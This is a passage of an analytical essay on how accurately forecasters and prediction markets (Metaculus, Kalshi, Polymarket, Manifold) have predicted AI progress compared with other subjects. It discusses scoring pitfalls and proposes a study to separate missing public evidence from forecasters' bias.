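The same improvements in language models raised scores on all the tests behind the tournament's four AI results, so the results may count less against the forecasters than they would if they were independent. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If one advance was enough to produce all four, that chance could be as high as the chance of the least likely result, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

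The truth must be somewhere between these extremes. An event with a probability of 8.6% is unlikely but not extraordinary, so one big surprise could just about explain the experts' record in the tournament. That explanation is less plausible for the superforecasters, at 2.3%. Steinhardt's second round also shows how closely the benchmarks are linked. In June 2023, GPT-4 held the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training in mathematics held the MATH record.

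Sudden advances also make it harder to judge forecasters by their medians. Suppose that each year there is a 30% chance that a new method lifts a score to 50%, and otherwise the score ends the year at 10%. The correct median forecast is 10%, which will be right in seven years out of ten and 40 points too low in the other three. Someone who remembers only the years when the score jumped will conclude that forecasters always expect too little. Looking at the forecasters' full range of probabilities avoids this mistake. The Hypermind forecasters fail this test too, because they gave a high score almost no chance when they should have given it a real one.

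No single advance explains all the misses. Minerva caused the 2022 miss, GPT-4 caused the 2023 miss on MMLU, and later reasoning models caused those at the Olympiad and on LiveCodeBench Pro. The forecasters were also mostly different people. But even if each group had been well calibrated and the surprises independent, all four medians would have been too low one time in 16, so the direction of the errors is only moderate evidence of bias. The size of the errors and the cases in which forecasters overlooked published results strengthen that evidence.

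Some forecasts also erred by predicting progress that was too fast. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, under which models would by then have completed eight-hour software tasks half the time. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, and the writer came to regard AGI before 2029 as much less likely. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events have moved at about 70 to 90% of the speed predicted in the scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario's writers could see the same public scores as the experts whose forecasts for 2026 were nearly reached by May.

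## Whether accuracy differs by subject across many questions

People remember the forecasts about Ukraine and the Olympiad because of how they turned out, so those forecasts can't show how accurate forecasters usually are. Large sets of resolved questions are better evidence, and in them accuracy varies by subject. But the largest sets, from Kalshi and Polymarket, don't treat AI as a separate subject. The sets that contain only AI questions are small and come mostly from Metaculus, where nobody trades.

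### Six subjects on Kalshi

To see whether a price means the same thing in different subjects, Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 yes/no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le fitted the line

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

If prices are calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. When b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and when it is below 1, they are too extreme. For political contracts on Kalshi a week to a month before closing, b was 1.83. At that value of b, if a is 0, a contract priced at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out.

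The table gives b at three lead times, and the Brier score with two of its components. Low reliability and high resolution are good.

| Subject on Kalshi | b, 12–24 hours ahead | b, 1 week to 1 month | b, over 1 month | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.147 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.083 |
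| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.172 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.174 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| Sport | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 0.185 | 0.000 | 0.063 |

Politics has the best Brier score and the worst calibration. Political traders were much better than others at telling which events would happen, but their prices were too close to 50%. Correcting this would improve the score from 0.119 to about 0.095.

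Le suggests that calibration depends on how much information is available, and gives sport as an example because scores, statistics and injury reports are public. Le doesn't test this, and a lack of information should mainly lower resolution rather than worsen calibration. Sport and weather have the lowest resolution of the six subjects, though both have plenty of public data. Public evidence could still improve forecasts, because an exchange can make any subject hard to predict through the questions it chooses. For example, if it sets a temperature threshold at the official forecast, the contract is close to an even bet however good the forecast is.

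These figures are also less precise than one would expect from 353 million trades, because many of the trades concern the same event. When Le accounted for this, the margins of error grew about fiftyfold, and roughly half of the variation in b turned out to be noise. Political prices were still too close to 50% after this adjustment, and the same pattern appeared on Polymarket.

### Where AI contracts fall

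None of Le's six subjects is AI or technology. Le classed 42.5% of Polymarket contracts as "Other", a mixed group that includes technology launches, celebrity events and memes. The study therefore can't show whether AI prices are more or less accurate than prices on other subjects.

Other researchers have a category for technology, but their counts differ widely. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, count 3,969 "Sci-Tech" contracts among about a million standard yes/no contracts on Polymarket. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 20,330 under "Science". The two datasets cover different contracts, but much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers labelled them. The share of AI contracts in either total is unknown.

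Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, calculated what people would have earned by buying Polymarket contracts and holding them until settlement. Across 3,647 technology contracts, purchases below 10 cents lost 21% on average, which means a 5-cent contract with that average loss was worth about 4 cents. The loss was 16% in politics and 15% in cryptocurrency, while sport showed no clear loss. On this measure, traders price technology about as well as politics, since the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. But the measure only tests whether long shots are overpriced, not how well traders tell likely events from unlikely ones.

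### The dispute over Metaculus's AI record

In 2023 Metaculus staff scored all the site's resolved questions about AI. They used the Brier score for the 64 yes/no questions and the continuous ranked probability score for the 88 numerical ones. Lower scores are better on both.

| | 64 yes/no questions | 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
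| Know-nothing forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The know-nothing forecast is 50% on every yes/no question, and an even spread over the allowed range on every numerical one.

The staff were answering an earlier analysis, which had found a Brier score of 0.237 for the community prediction and called that "near chance". They said the figure came from a small subset of the questions, and that the full set gave 0.207. They also argued that 0.207 is respectable if the questions are hard, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a worse score when an event's probability is between about 30% and 70%. On the numerical questions, they found less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that luck alone had put the community ahead of the know-nothing forecast.

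The reply answers the charge about chance, if chance means forecasting 50% every time. The base rate is a more demanding benchmark, but neither side used it. Always forecasting the share of such questions that resolve Yes would also score 0.207 if that share were about 29% or 71%. Metaculus doesn't give the share for its 64 questions. If it was 26%, the same as Polymarket's overall share, this method would have scored 0.19 and beaten the community prediction. If it was 40%, the method would have scored 0.24 and done clearly worse.

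On numerical questions, the community's error was 44% below that of the know-nothing forecast. This result looks stronger, but the know-nothing forecast spreads its probability evenly over a range chosen by the question's writer, and anyone who looks up the current value can usually rule out much of that range. A forecast that extends the recent trend would be a fairer comparison.

The category was also broad enough to include laws, company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do. Metaculus staff warn that a good record across all these questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

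### What the Open Philanthropy analysis found

In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money and 111 questions. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clearly resolved. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed.

The average log score on the AI questions was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher is better on this version of the score, and a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concludes that Metaculus narrowly beat chance, and that AI questions may be harder than others or may have attracted less careful forecasts.

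The gap may also reflect the width of the questions' ranges, because a score measured against an even spread depends on that width. Suppose Ruth expects a figure near 50 and the question allows anything from 0 to 100. If the question allowed 0 to 1,000 instead, the even spread would be ten times thinner, and Ruth's score would rise by ln 10, or about 2.3, without her knowing anything more. If Metaculus's scores use natural logarithms, ranges about four times as wide on the other questions would explain the whole difference between 0.701 and 2.17. The gap is therefore weak evidence that forecasters know less about AI than about other subjects.

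Prieto's findings on bias don't have this problem. He found no overall bias across the 69 questions, because errors on different types of question cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, though that could be chance.

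Anyone can count research papers or look up the list of the world's fastest supercomputers, yet forecasters expected too much growth in both. This is some evidence against the view that AI forecasts fail because the evidence is secret. However, Prieto doubts these measures because researchers mostly use those supercomputers for scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given half-year depends on conference deadlines.

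Lead time made no detectable difference to accuracy, whether a question resolved within a year or after about two. The number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100, also made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against the explanation that the poor record on AI questions comes from having too few participants.

A smaller Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020 had an average log score of 1.766 on its 11 resolved numerical questions. It was also about AI, but its forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. If two sets of AI questions on the same site can differ this much, a gap between AI and another subject may have causes other than the subject. Most of the questions Prieto analysed also came due before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The 2025 AI Digest survey found a different pattern, in which benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate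 but revenue forecasts were much too low.

### Why raw scores mislead

The 2024 US presidential election shows how much a score depends on the choice of questions. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) gives Polymarket's average Brier score as 0.166 on the national result, 0.167 on the seven closest states, and 0.040 over all 56 state and district contracts. The last score is better (lower) because most states were safe for one party. The 49 easier contracts must have averaged about 0.02.

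Lead time can have the same effect. In this invented example, forecasters are equally good at predicting war and AI, but most of the war questions have short lead times and most of the AI questions have long ones.

| Lead time | Brier score on either subject | War questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.05 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 months | 0.15 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 year | 0.20 | 10 | 60 |
| **Average score** | | **0.085** | **0.170** |

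The AI average is twice as bad, even though the forecasters would do equally well on any two questions with the same lead time. If they were 15% more accurate on AI questions at every lead time, the AI average would still be much worse, at 0.145.

Overlapping questions also distort scores. Exchanges often split one question into many contracts. The question of which company had the second-best AI model at the end of 2025 had 18, according to Accrue, a site that lists Polymarket contracts. Suppose traders give one company 60%, another 30%, and share the last 10% equally among the other 16. If the company at 30% wins, the traders backed the wrong favourite, but the average Brier score over the 18 contracts is still an excellent 0.047, because 16 of them were on companies that traders gave almost no chance.

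Grouping contracts by event can reverse a result. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long shots on Polymarket lost 6.3% on average when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when each event counted once, however many contracts it had.

Accuracy also differs by type of question. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined Polymarket's prices for 208 unscheduled events in wars and other conflicts. One day before the first public report of each event, the price was on the right side of 50% for only 56% of them. For 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, whose dates were public, it was on the right side every time. By this measure, the forecasts before the invasion of Ukraine were better than market prices usually are for war, though they came from Metaculus, which is not an exchange.

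Looking only at events that happened makes markets seem worse than they are. If a calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 40% chance and four happen, all four count as misses by this measure. Counting every contract makes markets seem better than they are, because 74% of Polymarket's yes/no contracts settle as No, so a trader who called everything unlikely would be right about three times out of four.

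Fan and colleagues also measured how much of the information in prices was about whether an event would happen and how much was about when. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that date traded at 20 cents, while one on a strike by the end of the year traded at 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely that year, but not so soon. Across 282 sets of contracts with different deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. This matters for AI because many AI questions are almost entirely about timing. For example, few people doubted that OpenAI would eventually release a GPT-5, but the date was uncertain.

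One way to adjust for difficulty is a skill score, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the company's own report, gives a skill score of 45.6% against chance over 1,141 markets. Hypermind (2026) reports 50.2% for yes/no questions and adds that predicting no change would have done worse than chance, so its questions weren't easy. The same calculation gives 17% for Metaculus's yes/no questions on AI. But the companies may have scored forecasts at different lead times, which could again explain part of the gap.

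A better approach is to compare forecasts of the same event. In *Calibration City*, wasabipesto, who developed a site that tracks forecasting accuracy, was reluctant to publish overall scores for platforms because their questions differ so much, and instead linked 931 markets on the same questions across platforms. Kalshi scored slightly better overall, and Metaculus scored best on science. This method works for comparing platforms but not subjects, because no question about AI has an exact equivalent about war.

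### Four kinds of AI question

Comparing different kinds of AI question removes some of these problems, since the subject and many of the forecasters are the same. On the view that markets need public evidence, forecasts should be best for leaderboards, which anyone can check daily, and worst for research breakthroughs. Release dates and benchmark scores should fall somewhere between. These are resolved examples with dated prices:

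| Question | Price and date | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 released by 10 August 2025 | 75%, that week (Polymarket) | Yes, on 7 August | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 released by 30 April 2026 | 98.9%, 23 April (Polymarket) | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Best RE-Bench score of 2025 between 1.0 and 1.2 | 19%, May 2025 (Manifold) | Yes, 1.13 | 0.66 |
| AI wins Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | 45%, 12 July 2025 (Manifold) | Yes, announced 19 July | 0.30 |

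The GPT-5 price comes from Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*, and *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (Goldman, 2025) confirms the launch date. Public hints, including press leaks and Sam Altman's remarks on a podcast, had moved the price. Some people also suspected that insiders were buying.

The effect of a leak is clearer for GPT-5.5. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the price of a release by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% in a week, after a leak through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Without news, the price would have fallen as the deadline approached, so traders were reacting to news. *Market Insights on the Launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.5* (Value the Markets) reports that the 30 April contract rose from 98% to 100% within a day when the model launched.

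The pattern fits the public-evidence view, because the release dates leaked and the Olympiad result didn't, but four examples can't establish it. In all four the answer was Yes, and people write fewer articles about launches that traders expected but that never happened. The RE-Bench price also dates from seven months before the deadline, while the others come from the last week or so. That price was the probability of one range among several, so the score overstates how serious an error 19% was.

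Leaderboard contracts should give the clearest evidence, and they attract much more trading than other AI contracts. Struct lists 12,396 traders and $6 million of volume for the contract on whether Google would have the best model at the end of 2025, about 13 times as many traders as bet on the 2025 Olympiad.

The rules are unusually exact. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the winner of the August 2025 contest would be the company with the highest score on the Arena text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on August 31, with "style control" (an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers) turned off. Ties would go to the company that came first alphabetically.

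Google won that contest. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier in the month, and Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* shows some traders buying OpenAI at average prices from about 16 to 52 cents. A 16% forecast would have scored 0.03, and a 52% forecast 0.27. Without the dates of those trades, the contest can't be compared with the examples in the table.

Two prices from August 2026 show how much lead time matters. On August 14, traders on Kalshi gave Anthropic's Claude about a 66% chance of leading at the end of the year. On August 16, a contract on Anthropic leading at the end of August traded at 97 cents, according to Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August 2026?*. Traders had the same public ranking to consult in both cases. With two weeks left, they needed only to look up the leader and judge whether a rival would release something better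 in time. A good score on such a contract therefore shows little foresight unless it beats the score from simply predicting that the current leader will stay in front.

### A study that would isolate public information

A fair comparison would start with every question that opened in a given period, including the uninteresting ones that resolved No. Researchers would then measure how much the public knew on the date of each forecast. They could give independent judges an archive of everything published by that date, hide the market price and the outcome, and ask them to rate the strength of the evidence. They can't use the forecast itself as the measure, or treat a surprising result as a sign that evidence was missing, because then no result could count against the theory that accuracy depends on public information.

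Next, researchers would compare AI questions with questions on other subjects that had equally strong evidence. The questions would need the same form, similar numbers of forecasters and the same lead time, counted forward from the day each question opened. Multiple contracts on the same event would count as one. If a question has several deadlines, the researchers could separate errors about timing from errors about whether the event would happen, as Fan and colleagues do.

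If missing evidence explains forecasters' record on AI, the gap in accuracy between AI and other subjects should mostly disappear on questions where public evidence is strong. If forecasters still underestimate AI progress on those questions, the problem is how they use the evidence. This comparison would still leave some doubt, because subjects with more public evidence may also attract better forecasters.

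An experiment could remove that doubt. The organisers would randomly assign forecasters to three groups and ask them all the same AI questions on the same day. The first group would get only the questions. The second would also get a file of current scores, relevant papers and recent trends. The third would get all of that plus the companies' unpublished test results, after promising not to trade or talk. Any advantage of the second group over the first would show how much accuracy forecasters lose by not finding public evidence, and any advantage of the third over the second would show how much they lose to secrecy. The third group would be hard to arrange, since companies guard those results.

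Having few questions also makes differences in accuracy hard to detect. If forecasters are calibrated and typically say 20%, the Brier score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.24 from luck alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.05 between two separate sets of questions, researchers would need about 360 independent questions in each set. Metaculus had 64 yes/no questions on AI in total. Asking every group the same questions cancels some of the luck. In a simple example, this reduces the number needed to about 140, but even that many independent questions on AI would be hard to find.
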